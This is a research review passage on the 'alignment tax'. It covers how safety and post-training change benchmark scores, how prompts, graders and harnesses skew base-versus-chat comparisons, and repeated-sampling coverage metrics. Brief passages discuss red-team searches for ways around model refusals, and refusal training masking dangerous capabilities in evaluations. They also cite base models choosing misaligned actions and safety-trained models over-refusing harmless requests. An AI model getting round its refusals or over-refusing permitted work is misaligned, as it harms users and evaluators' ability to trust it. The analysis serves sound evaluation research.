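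Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models on four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer questions beyond their knowledge. They used system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message) of seven strengths to raise or lower each propensity. In most cases, the correlation between the prompted and measured propensity was at least 0.9, although for one model's introversion it was only 0.12. A tester can therefore change much of what a model tends to do without changing its weights.

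They then tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. On six existing benchmarks, they trained one program to predict success from ratings of each question's difficulty on 18 abilities, and a second to use ratings for three propensities as well. They scored each program by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On benchmarks left out of training, the propensity ratings raised this score by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of the 12 models. On benchmarks that were represented in training, the improvement was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Propensities explain little of the variation in ordinary test scores, at least as this method measures them.

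A model's readiness to answer can affect its score on some tests. In one experiment, half of the 360 questions had no answer in the accompanying text, so a model lost points if it was too ready to answer or too ready to give up. Training a model to admit ignorance more often could change its score on such a test without changing what it knows. A tester who compared only typical scores might report the change as an alignment tax or as a gain in ability.

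*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026), by several of the same researchers, presents a wider set of test questions covering 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the need for power. One language model wrote the questions with an intended ideal band for each, and another estimated the band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of the 8,374 usable questions and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%. This is moderate agreement for a scale of only seven levels, and it concerns the questions rather than the behavior of any tested model.

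### Whether a best score measures anything stable

Voudouris and colleagues object to the search for worst cases, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behavior, because it covers a "tiny, adversarially selected region" of the possible contexts. If a team tries 50 ways of getting around a model's refusals and one works, the team has learned about that one but not how the model would behave in contexts that nobody contrived. Another team with other ideas might get a different result.

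They are equally critical of averages. Someone could measure the temperature of a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including unlabeled tubes of liquid, a piece of chocolate and a hand. If five of them reacted, the tea's temperature would be "62.5%". The number would tend to be higher for hotter tea, but it would also depend on which indicators happened to be available. They think a score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark has the same defect.

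The best reply is that a danger test need not measure an average tendency. If a model produces working attack code in one context, it can produce attack code, and a determined attacker will search for that context. Voudouris and colleagues grant that such searches provide qualitative evidence of danger. Harding and Sharadin normally require reliable success before they credit a model with a capability, but they add in a note that for some harmful capabilities, success in a single situation may be cause for concern. Voudouris and colleagues also compare a model behind safety filters to a fragile glass in a protective box. A hard enough shake can still break the glass, so they say safety evaluations may need to examine the underlying model more thoroughly.

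A maximal score is also less arbitrary than the objection implies if the tester states the methods and budget and uses separate tasks to choose between methods. Another team can then repeat the measurement and should get a similar result. The objection still holds for methods outside the stated set, because the score provides little information about them.

A tester could combine elicitation with the proposal of Voudouris and colleagues by keeping the best elicitation method fixed, making the tasks gradually harder and recording where the model begins to fail. The tester may then be able to use the resulting curve to estimate performance on tasks that are too dangerous to run. This works only if the same features make harmless and dangerous tasks difficult, and Voudouris and colleagues call finding such features the primary scientific challenge. Refusal training adds another difficulty, because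 a model may attempt every harmless task but refuse the dangerous ones, and the harmless data would not show that change. Testing a helpful-only model would reduce this problem.

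## Single-attempt comparisons of base and post-trained models

Most claims about the alignment tax rest on scores from a single attempt at each task. Those scores depend on the prompt, its format and the program that grades the answers, so changing the setup can widen, erase or reverse the difference between two models.

### How the claim arose

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits the first study of the tax to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. A year later Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to models of several sizes. The smaller models then did worse on a wide range of tests. For the models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights, the measured effect depended on the prompt. They improved when it held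 only the question, and did about as well as before when it also held worked examples.

To reduce the tax, Ouyang and colleagues, who built InstructGPT at OpenAI in 2022, mixed pre-training text back into the reinforcement learning so that the model kept training on what it had learned earlier. Many developers also penalize a model for moving away from its starting point, as in Li and Liu's formula. In 2023 Yong Lin and colleagues studied the tax more broadly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that model merging, which averages the weights from before and after training, worked best but still left a slight loss.

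### The size of the tax in recent tests

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a difference on one evaluation metric:

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre; D) − Φ(θ_safe; D)

Φ is the score, D is the set of test questions, θ_pre is the weights of the pre-trained model, and θ_safe is the weights after safety training. A positive result means a loss of performance. The formula has no term for the prompt or the grader, so Φ includes the tester's choice of both.

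Their experiments applied further safety training to two chat models, not to base models, so the results measure the effect of that extra training and not of post-training as a whole. The fullest version had two steps, supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. The table gives the scores of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on the six tests of general ability. The averages are simple means of the six scores.

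| Test | Before | After standard safety training | After training with gradient projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.90 | 0.28 | 3.28 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22.90 | 26.94 | 27.95 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 71.07 | 69.00 | 70.00 |
| IFEval (obeying explicit instructions) | 67.28 | 43.25 | 57.67 |
| HHH (choosing helpful, honest, harmless answers) | 86.61 | 84.53 | 84.98 |
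| AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading wording) | 46.30 | 34.51 | 43.73 |
| Average | 49.34 | 43.09 | 47.94 |

Standard training lowered scores by about 6 points on average, but the change varied widely by test. Scores fell by 24 points on IFEval and 2 on MMLU, and rose by 4 on GPQA. The GPQA gain means little because the questions have four options and every score is close to what guessing would give. Scores for the second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fell by about 5 points on average.

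Gradient projection is the remedy that Sun and colleagues propose. Each training step normally follows the safety gradient g, the change in weights that improves the safety objective fastest. Their method also computes gradients on small samples of general tasks and removes the part of g that lies along them:

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general-task gradients. For a small enough step, the change that remains after projection doesn't alter performance on the sample tasks, though it may still affect other tasks. The method cut the average loss to about 1.4 points for Llama and 1.9 for Qwen. Model merging did slightly better for Llama, with a loss of 1.1 points, but the merged model scored only 83 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, compared with 94 for projection and almost 100 for standard training. A small loss may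 therefore only mean that the training had less effect.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax so that any gain counts as zero, which biases the average upward when scores are noisy. If training had no effect and the measured difference had a standard error of 3 points, the average reported tax would still be about 1.2 points. Sun, Liu and colleagues also write that safety training makes reasoning models refuse more harmless requests, an effect that a mathematics benchmark would mostly miss because few of its problems look harmful.

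Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have shown larger losses. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One version of the data, DirectRefusal, put a short fixed thought before each refusal, while the other, SafeChain, included long reasoning. The last column gives the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

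| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal lowered the model's score by 31 points, far more than chance could explain, and left it worse at these tests than before it learned to reason at length. The 7-point drop from SafeChain is less certain. The drop on AIME is three problems out of thirty, and the average drop has a standard error of roughly 4 points if the questions are independent. Results also varied between models. On GPQA, SafeChain lowered the score of a DeepSeek model by 1 point and that of a model named LIMO by 8 points, and LIMO gave harmful answers about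 as often as before (30.5% against 29.5%).

The DirectRefusal result may reflect too little computation rather than lost knowledge. Five passes through 1,000 examples of brief thinking could teach a model to think briefly about everything, including mathematics problems that it needs longer to solve. A tester could check this by making the retrained model think for as long as it did before. If its accuracy recovered, the training would have changed how long the model thinks by default, though the model would still score lower in ordinary use.

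The newest measurement comes from *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026). Yuan fine-tuned a small Qwen model, then trained it with DPO on pairs of answers about company filings, repeating the DPO run with eight random seeds. Most pairs compared a long analysis with a shorter version that left out its numbers and dates, so the model was trained on answer preferences rather than safety. DPO lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points at extracting three facts from a passage, 3.52 points at writing a command for a software tool, and 30.16 points at sorting queries under five labels (from 93.75% to 63.59%).

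Yuan also tested whether the small losses were reliably small. Many studies report "no significant difference", but a test with too few questions can give that result even when the loss is real. Yuan instead required the confidence intervals for the change to lie entirely within 5 points of zero. The extraction task met this standard, but the tool task did not, because one interval reached a loss of 5.31 points. The sorting task had the largest loss, possibly because it calls for a bare label, the format least like the long answers in the training data. Yuan does not claim to have shown the cause, since the study covered only three tasks.

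Some reported changes in the tax are harder to interpret. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) concludes that better training data eliminated the tax between two generations of Qwen models. It bases this on a statistic called coupling rather than on scores before and after training, and the two generations differed in more than their data.

Capability loss can also arise before post-training begins. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's pre-training data, where they made up about 1% of the text. The resulting base model chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios drawn from the same source material, down from 45%. The average over seven capability tests fell by at most 4 points. Subtracting a post-trained model's score from its base model's would miss that loss, because the base model already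 has it.

### From question to score

Several steps lie between a question and a score, and each can favor one of the models.

The first is the format of the prompt. Developers train a chat model on text in a chat template, which uses special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A base model has usually seen no such markers, and its output depends heavily on how the prompt ends. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), models predicted whether a person would accept or reject an offer. When the prompt ended inside a structured record, at the point where the decision belonged, base models put about 90% of their probability on the possible decisions. With a looser ending, they put less than 10% on them. A tester who used only the looser prompt might have concluded that base models could not do the task.

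Worked examples can help either kind of model. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its scores count a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeds, so they are not single-attempt results, but the prompt clearly affected them. Without examples, the chat version of Llama3-70B scored 32.7 points below its base model. Adding eight examples recovered nearly all of the apparent loss without any change to the weights, with the chat version scoring 91.5% against the base model's 95.4%.

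A few examples in the prompt can also produce much of the effect of post-training, though in 2023 many researchers assumed that a base model needed extensive fine-tuning to serve as an assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) put a system prompt and three example answers in front of each request. The answers were written in the style of a chatbot, acknowledging the question, listing details and closing with a summary and any safety warnings. On a set of 1,000 instructions, base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat in reply quality.

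Lin and colleagues studied what post-training had changed by generating answers with a chat model and checking how highly the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The models differed most on tokens that were largely stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or that belonged to warnings and refusals. Lin and colleagues concluded that the knowledge in the answers came mainly from the base model.

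The difference may be larger in use than the percentages make it look. In the three pairs examined most closely, 5 to 7% of the chat model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three. In a 200-token answer, that is 10 to 14 places where the base model would probably have written something else, and one of them may be the "cannot" that starts a refusal. The base model was also continuing text that the chat model had already begun. The evidence that a few examples can make a base model behave like an assistant is good, but it is less informative about hard problems, where one different step can ruin a solution.

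The last step is grading, in which a program finds the answer in the model's output and decides whether it matches the correct one. Munjal and colleagues graded the same Qwen3-14B outputs on MATH-500 with two programs. The chat model scored 10.8 points below its base model with a standard grader (78.0% against 88.8%), but only 0.8 points below with a grader named Math-Verify (84.4% against 85.2%). For Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion weights, which version scored higher depended on the grader, though the gap was less than half a point either way.

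Yuan nearly reported a change in answer format as a collapse in accuracy. Partway through training, accuracy on the extraction task appeared to drop to 61.6% because the model had begun to write "Item 1" where the answer key had "1", or the reverse, and the grader accepted only exact matches. Counting the two forms as equal gave an accuracy of 98.8%.

### Crossing the model with the format

In most comparisons the model and the format change together, because the tester gives the base model plain text and the chat model its template. Write B for the base model's score and P for the post-trained model's. The usual difference then has two parts:

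B(plain) − P(chat) = [B(plain) − P(plain)] + [P(plain) − P(chat)]

The first bracket is the effect of training when the format is held constant, and the second is the effect of the format on the post-trained model. A tester who measures only the left-hand side cannot separate the two effects.

Shapira and colleagues ran all four combinations on 120 pairs of base and post-trained models. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation and in two repeated games of cooperation and coordination. In each pair, the winner was the model whose predictions correlated better with what people did. The researchers read the predictions from the probabilities each model gave the possible decisions, so they didn't need to sample or parse an answer. They dropped a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on those decisions.

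| Format | Wins for base models per win for post-trained models |
|---|---|
| Each model in its usual format | 9.7 |
| Both in plain text | 5.0 |
| Both in the chat template | 5.3 |

When both models were given the same format, the ratio fell by roughly half, but base models stayed well ahead, even in a template they had not been trained to use. Base models also won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten rewordings of the prompt, including one that told the model to predict what a human would do and others that gave it a selfish or emotional character.

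Post-trained models had the advantage in some other kinds of decision. They won by 4.1 to 1 in games played only once and by 2.2 to 1 on choices between lotteries. They also won the first round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games but began to lose in the second. Shapira and colleagues explain this as a bias toward how people ought to behave. Post-training rewards answers that people approve of, while players who have a history with each other bluff and retaliate.

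They infer that the post-trained models still have the relevant knowledge, since general damage would have hurt performance on every task. The reversal is good evidence against general damage, but it does not rule out a narrower loss, and none of their prompts recovered the missing predictions. Fine-tuning the post-trained models on a few of the games would be a stronger test.

### Refusal, format and missing knowledge

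A lower score after post-training can have three causes, and they call for different checks.

A model may refuse or hedge. If it can solve 80% of a set of harmless tasks but refuses 5% of them at random, it will score 76%. Someone who wants to know what the model can do should exclude the refusals, as Harding and Sharadin recommend, which recovers the 80% as long as the refusals are unrelated to difficulty. If the model mostly refuses hard tasks, its score on the rest will overstate its ability. Someone who relies on the model for daily work should use the 76%, because a refusal is as useless to them as a wrong answer. A good report gives separate figures for correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. Without them, Llama's fall on SimpleQA from 1.90 to 0.28 could mean that it knew less or that it declined to guess more often.

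A format mismatch is usually the easiest cause to detect, because the tester can read the outputs or grade them more leniently. In the sorting task in Yuan's study, format can explain at most a third of the loss in accuracy. By the end of training, 10.6% of the answers used labels outside the permitted five, many of them invented in the style of the permitted ones, and 25.8% used a permitted label that was wrong. Even if all the answers with unpermitted labels were counted as correct, accuracy would have been about 74%, almost 20 points below where it started.

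Any remaining loss would be knowledge that no tested method recovers, and the evidence for such a loss is mixed. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) gave six pairs of small base and post-trained models sentences from scientific papers, cut off before a technical term, and recorded how highly each model ranked that term. The models did not have to follow instructions or produce answers that a program could parse. Base models generally did better. Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 got worse in all four fields after post-training, while Qwen2-1.5B and Llama3.1-8B changed less and occasionally improved. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that developers do not optimize chat models for continuing text, so part of the loss may be a change in how the models write.

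He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, instead trained a simple classifier to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones using only a model's internal activity. It worked about equally well on the base and chat versions of three models. But the chat versions scored significantly higher when asked directly which of two sentences was better. Post-training therefore seems to have improved the models' access to grammatical knowledge they already had. However, a classifier can find information that a model never uses, and basic grammar may survive training that damages rarer knowledge.

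### Same prompt or best prompt

A fair comparison could mean giving both models the same prompt or giving each model the prompt that suits it best. Munjal and colleagues' GSM8K results for Kimi-K2 show how much this choice can affect the comparison. These scores again count a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeds.

| Rule | Base model | Chat model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, no examples | 98.9 | 67.7 | −31.2 |
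| Same prompt, eight examples | 97.9 | 95.8 | −2.1 |
| Better of the two prompts for each | 98.9 | 95.8 | −3.1 |

The same-prompt rule shows what will happen if a user replaces one model with the other and changes nothing else. It also isolates the effect of training, but only for that prompt, which may suit one model better. The best protection against this is to run the comparison in both formats, as Shapira and colleagues did. If the difference has the same sign in both, the choice of format did not create it.

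The best-prompt rule compares the two models' maximal performance, so it is the right one for measuring lost ability. It works only if the tester searches equally hard for both models' best performance, and Munjal and colleagues did not aim for that. They used a decoding method that starts answers from several different first tokens for the base models, and ordinary random sampling for the chat models. The 3.1 points in the last row could therefore come from the decoding method and not from any ability the chat model had lost.

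Neither rule matches how most people use a chat model, which is in its own template, without worked examples, and without ever seeing the base model. For them the relevant comparison is between two chat models that differ only in the training under dispute, each in its normal format, with refusals counted as failures. Of the studies here, Huang and colleagues come closest to this, since they tested the same reasoning model before and after safety training. The 31-point drop they found is a real loss to anyone who uses the retrained model as it comes, even if a longer chain of thought would restore the ability.

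## Repeated-attempt comparisons of base and post-trained models

When a model fails a task once, a tester cannot tell whether it always fails or succeeds one time in ten. Post-training can affect these two kinds of task differently, so many researchers now let both the base model and the post-trained model try each task dozens or hundreds of times.

### Accuracy, coverage and consistency

Repeated attempts give three scores.

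- **Accuracy**, or pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.
- **Coverage**, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- **Consistency** is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, coverage over k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k and consistency is p^k. The tester averages each score across tasks.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten tasks 10% of the time. Its post-trained version solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

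| Attempts | Base coverage | Post-trained coverage | Base consistency | Post-trained consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% | 10% | 54% |
| 4 | 34% | 60% | 0.01% | 39% |
| 16 | 81% | 60% | about 0% | 11% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% | about 0% | 0.07% |

The post-trained model is far better for someone who will try only once. From nine attempts on, the base model has higher coverage, because the post-trained model never solves four of the tasks, however many attempts it gets.

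In practice the tester doesn't know p and has to estimate coverage from a limited number of attempts. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. With two successes in ten attempts, for example, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain none, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)^5 would give 67%, and that simpler method is too low on average.

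Accuracy under ordinary settings measures typical performance. Coverage at a large k measures one kind of maximal performance, in which the only elicitation is more attempts and a perfect judge picks out any success.

### How the debate began

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the debate over these curves with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models' mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another comparison, the trained model started nearly 30 points ahead, but the base model still overtook it.

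Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. They concluded that the training had led the models to produce more often the solutions they already sometimes produced, without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend coverage.

The base and post-trained models received the same prompt, without worked examples. The base models often responded with badly formatted or meaningless text, so the prompt probably put them at a disadvantage. That makes their lead at high k more convincing, but it also means that the gap at one attempt is partly due to the prompt.

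### The Sharpening Tax

Base models see a great deal of mathematics and code in pre-training, so a result from those fields might not hold elsewhere. Agent tasks are a harder test, since a model has to call tools in an exact format and react to what they return. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on such tasks. The models came from four families and had between 3 and 35 billion weights. Each tried every task 128 times on three benchmarks:

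- BFCL, 200 tasks in which a model makes a series of function calls and a program checks the resulting state
- WebShop, 500 shopping requests in a simulated store with 1,000 products, where only a fully matching purchase counts
- ACEBench, 770 tool-use tasks, of which only 20 are multi-turn agent tasks

The clearest loss of coverage was for gemma-4-31B on WebShop. With one attempt per task, the post-trained version solved about 40% of the tasks and the base model about 18%. The base model overtook it after roughly three attempts, and by 128 attempts had solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once, compared with 56.0% for the post-trained version.

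| Result of 128 attempts at a task | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt succeeded | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Some attempts succeeded | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| No attempt succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training moved tasks from the middle row to both extremes. A third of the tasks were solved only by the base model, and 1.4% only by the post-trained model. "No attempt succeeded" does not mean that success was impossible, because a model with a 2.3% chance of solving a task on each attempt would still fail all 128 attempts about one time in twenty.

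To summarize a whole curve in one number, Oh and colleagues first calculate how much a model gains from retrying:

S(K) = [1/(K − 1)] · Σ (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1), summed over k = 1, …, K − 1

Each term is the coverage still to be gained after k attempts, divided by the failure rate at one attempt. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when many first attempts fail and later ones succeed, especially if the success comes late. The Sharpening Tax is the base model's value minus the post-trained model's:

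Tax(K) = S_base(K) − S_post(K)

In the invented example with ten tasks, S(64) is 0.157 for the base model and 0.002 for the post-trained one, so the tax is 0.155.

At 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark. Estimating it also takes fairly few attempts. The tax from eight attempts on half of the tasks predicted the tax from 32 attempts on the other half, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

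A post-trained model can have a positive tax without losing coverage. If post-training had produced a model that solved each of the ten invented tasks 99% of the time, that model would beat the base model at every number of attempts. Its tax would still be 0.141, almost as high as for the model that lost four tasks, because a model that nearly always succeeds on the first attempt gains little from retrying. In the study, the post-trained model had higher coverage than the base model at 128 attempts in 12 of the 36 combinations with a positive tax.

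Comparing coverage directly gives a more mixed result than counting positive taxes. The table groups the 42 combinations by whether the study's 95% confidence interval for the difference in coverage excludes zero.

| Benchmark | Base model higher | Post-trained model higher | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| WebShop | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| ACEBench | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 13 | 11 |

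Model size explains part of this pattern. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the largest base model in each family overtook its post-trained version at about 22 attempts, while the smallest never did within 128. Small base models often couldn't write a valid tool call, and post-training taught them to. Large ones could already solve many of the tasks occasionally, so they had more coverage to lose.

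### Which model gets the harness

A base model has no built-in format for calling tools, so Oh and colleagues wrote a simple harness for it. The harness lists the available tools as Python functions, specifies a standard data format for calls, and gives no solved examples. It also stops the model if the model starts writing the tool's reply. The post-trained models used their own chat templates and each benchmark's standard setup.

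Oh and colleagues tested eight of the pairs with and without the harness, allowing 32 attempts per task. Without it, each base model had to use the chat template and tool-call format of its post-trained version, and six of the eight base models scored zero on BFCL. The harness raised the base models' average coverage on BFCL from 15% to 49%. It lowered the post-trained models' average from 62% to 37%, probably because it removed the format they were trained on. The post-trained gemma-4-31B fell from 83.0% to 21.5%.

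The next table gives average coverage for the eight pairs, with the base models' figure first.

| Who gets the harness | BFCL | WebShop | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 15.2 / 61.9 | 39.5 / 51.8 | 89.2 / 87.4 |
| Both models | 49.1 / 37.1 | 49.2 / 48.2 | 87.7 / 84.4 |
| The base model only | 49.1 / 61.9 | 49.2 / 51.8 | 87.7 / 87.4 |
| Each model uses whichever setup suits it | 50.2 / 62.4 | 50.3 / 54.5 | 89.9 / 88.7 |

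On BFCL, the post-trained models lead by 47 points when no model has the harness, and the base models lead by 12 points when all of them do. Both rules treat the two kinds of model identically but produce opposite results, so using the same procedure for both does not make a comparison neutral. The main comparison uses the rule in the third row, which comes close to giving each model its better setup. The rule in the last row gives each model exactly its better setup, but it slightly inflates both scores because the setup is chosen on the same tasks used for scoring.

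On WebShop, the base version of gemma-4-31B still outscores the post-trained version under most of these rules. At 32 attempts, the base model scored 78.4% with the harness, while the post-trained model scored 52.0% without it and 54.4% with it. The base model fell behind only when neither model had the harness, scoring 38.8% against 52.0%.

Oh and colleagues may also have held back some of the post-trained models by turning off their thinking mode, which lets them reason at length before acting, in the main comparison. They wanted to treat all the model families alike, and they counted attempts rather than tokens, so a model that thought at length would have used more computation per attempt. Both reasons are sensible for a study of repeated sampling. To measure lost ability, however, a study should let the post-trained model use its best method and limit total tokens for both models.

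In a smaller test on BFCL, they turned on thinking for gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The post-trained models' accuracy and coverage improved, but the base models still caught up when given many attempts, and the tax did not become negative. They did not report the same test on WebShop, where the loss of coverage was largest.

Raising the sampling temperature can also recover some coverage. Oh and colleagues did this with the largest post-trained model in each family, which usually improved coverage at larger budgets but never improved accuracy. The recovered coverage had been hidden rather than lost. The higher temperature had little effect on the post-trained gemma-4-31B, so its missing WebShop solutions are either gone or need another kind of elicitation.

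### Why rare successes disappear

Under the reweighting formula, rewarding correct answers should make every correct answer more likely, however rare it was. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how real training can do the opposite. Many developers use a method called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and scores every answer against the group's average:

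Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward for one answer, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. When every answer in the group is wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer. Training on easier problems also changes weights that all problems share and makes the model's answers less varied, so the rare solution may disappear before training has rewarded it often enough to preserve it. Zhou therefore expects most of the lost coverage to come from problems that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. The model keeps solving easier problems, and it has little coverage to lose on harder ones.

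If this account is right, the loss is a side effect of how developers train models, and they could reduce it. Zhou did so by keeping the trained model close to the base model on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. In three training runs on competition mathematics, this improved both accuracy and coverage compared with ordinary GRPO.

Oh and colleagues tried a different remedy, raising the sampling temperature during training for problems the model kept failing and lowering it for those it had mastered. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 20.7% to 46.5% but cut coverage at 128 attempts from 76.6% to 55.0%. With the adjusted temperature, accuracy rose to 61.1% and coverage fell less, to 69.7%. These are averages of five runs tested on only 64 tasks, and the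 confidence intervals for coverage under the two training methods overlap.

### Training that widened coverage

In other experiments, reinforcement learning increased coverage. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a model with a billion weights from scratch and saved copies along the way. They trained several models from each copy, including one with reinforcement learning alone and one with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions followed by reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32. It raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% for an early copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens, though some runs on the earliest copies failed to improve.

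When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, pass@1 continued to rise but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues therefore attribute sharpening to fine-tuning. But fine-tuning had raised pass@32 considerably, so coverage after both stages was no lower than at the start. They also found that fine-tuning lowered scores on six tests unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. If that holds for larger models, some of the alignment tax may come from supervised fine-tuning.

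Their explanation does not fit Yue and colleagues' mathematics results, in which models lost coverage even though reinforcement learning was also applied directly to base models. Several differences could account for the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and the curves might have crossed later. Their model was small and only partly trained, so, like the smallest models in Oh and colleagues' study, it had more room to improve and less coverage to lose. Direct reinforcement learning was also less effective on harder competition problems until Bansal and colleagues added more mathematics to the pre-training data.

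*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that curriculum training, which chooses problems according to what a model can currently solve, raised pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The researchers gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those at the edge of its ability. They fine-tuned it on teacher-written solutions to 20 such problems, then applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the cycle three times.

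The starting models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting each model separately. The trained models solved 226 of these but still left 350 problems unsolved in total, so they must have failed 38 that the starting models had solved. Some changes in both directions are luck, because a model that very rarely solves a problem may solve it in one set of 256 attempts and not in the next.

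The experiment provides limited evidence about base models for two reasons. Only one of the five starting models, Qwen2.5-7B, was a base model, and after training it solved 15 of 50 previously unsolved problems. The others had already been post-trained, so their gains could include coverage that earlier training had suppressed. The teacher's solutions also added outside information, and Li and Liu would attribute any new ability to those solutions rather than to the reward. However, the training used only about 60 solutions per model, far fewer than ordinary distillation uses.

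In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they study models in different states. Qu asks whether the model, before training, can sometimes produce a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately.

- If it can do both, reinforcement learning mainly makes existing solutions more frequent.
- If it can carry out the steps but almost never combines them, training may teach it a new combination.
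- If it can't carry out some of the steps, it needs other data first.

In experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, Qu found that reinforcement learning failed if the model never produced a complete solution during training, even when it knew every step. Reinforcement learning worked well after a modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps, which fits Cai and colleagues' use of a few worked solutions. These results also mean that finding sharpening in one model is weak evidence about what the same training would do to another.

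### Lucky answers

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, even by guessing. Random guessing among four options has a 99% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 16 attempts. With 30 possible answers, reaching 99% takes 136 guesses.

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) found this problem in a set of probability questions with only 30 distinct test answers. The model they started from got every question right at least once in 8,192 attempts. They propose Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which a model's success rate is at least τ. In the invented example, the base model has a Cover@0.05 of 100% and a Cover@0.2 of zero, while the post-trained model scores 60% on both.

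Dragoi and colleagues show that coverage is a weighted average of this measure, where G(τ) stands for Cover@τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

With one attempt, all values of τ count equally. With 64 attempts, values below 0.1 carry 99.9% of the weight, so the score depends almost entirely on whether a model succeeds occasionally.

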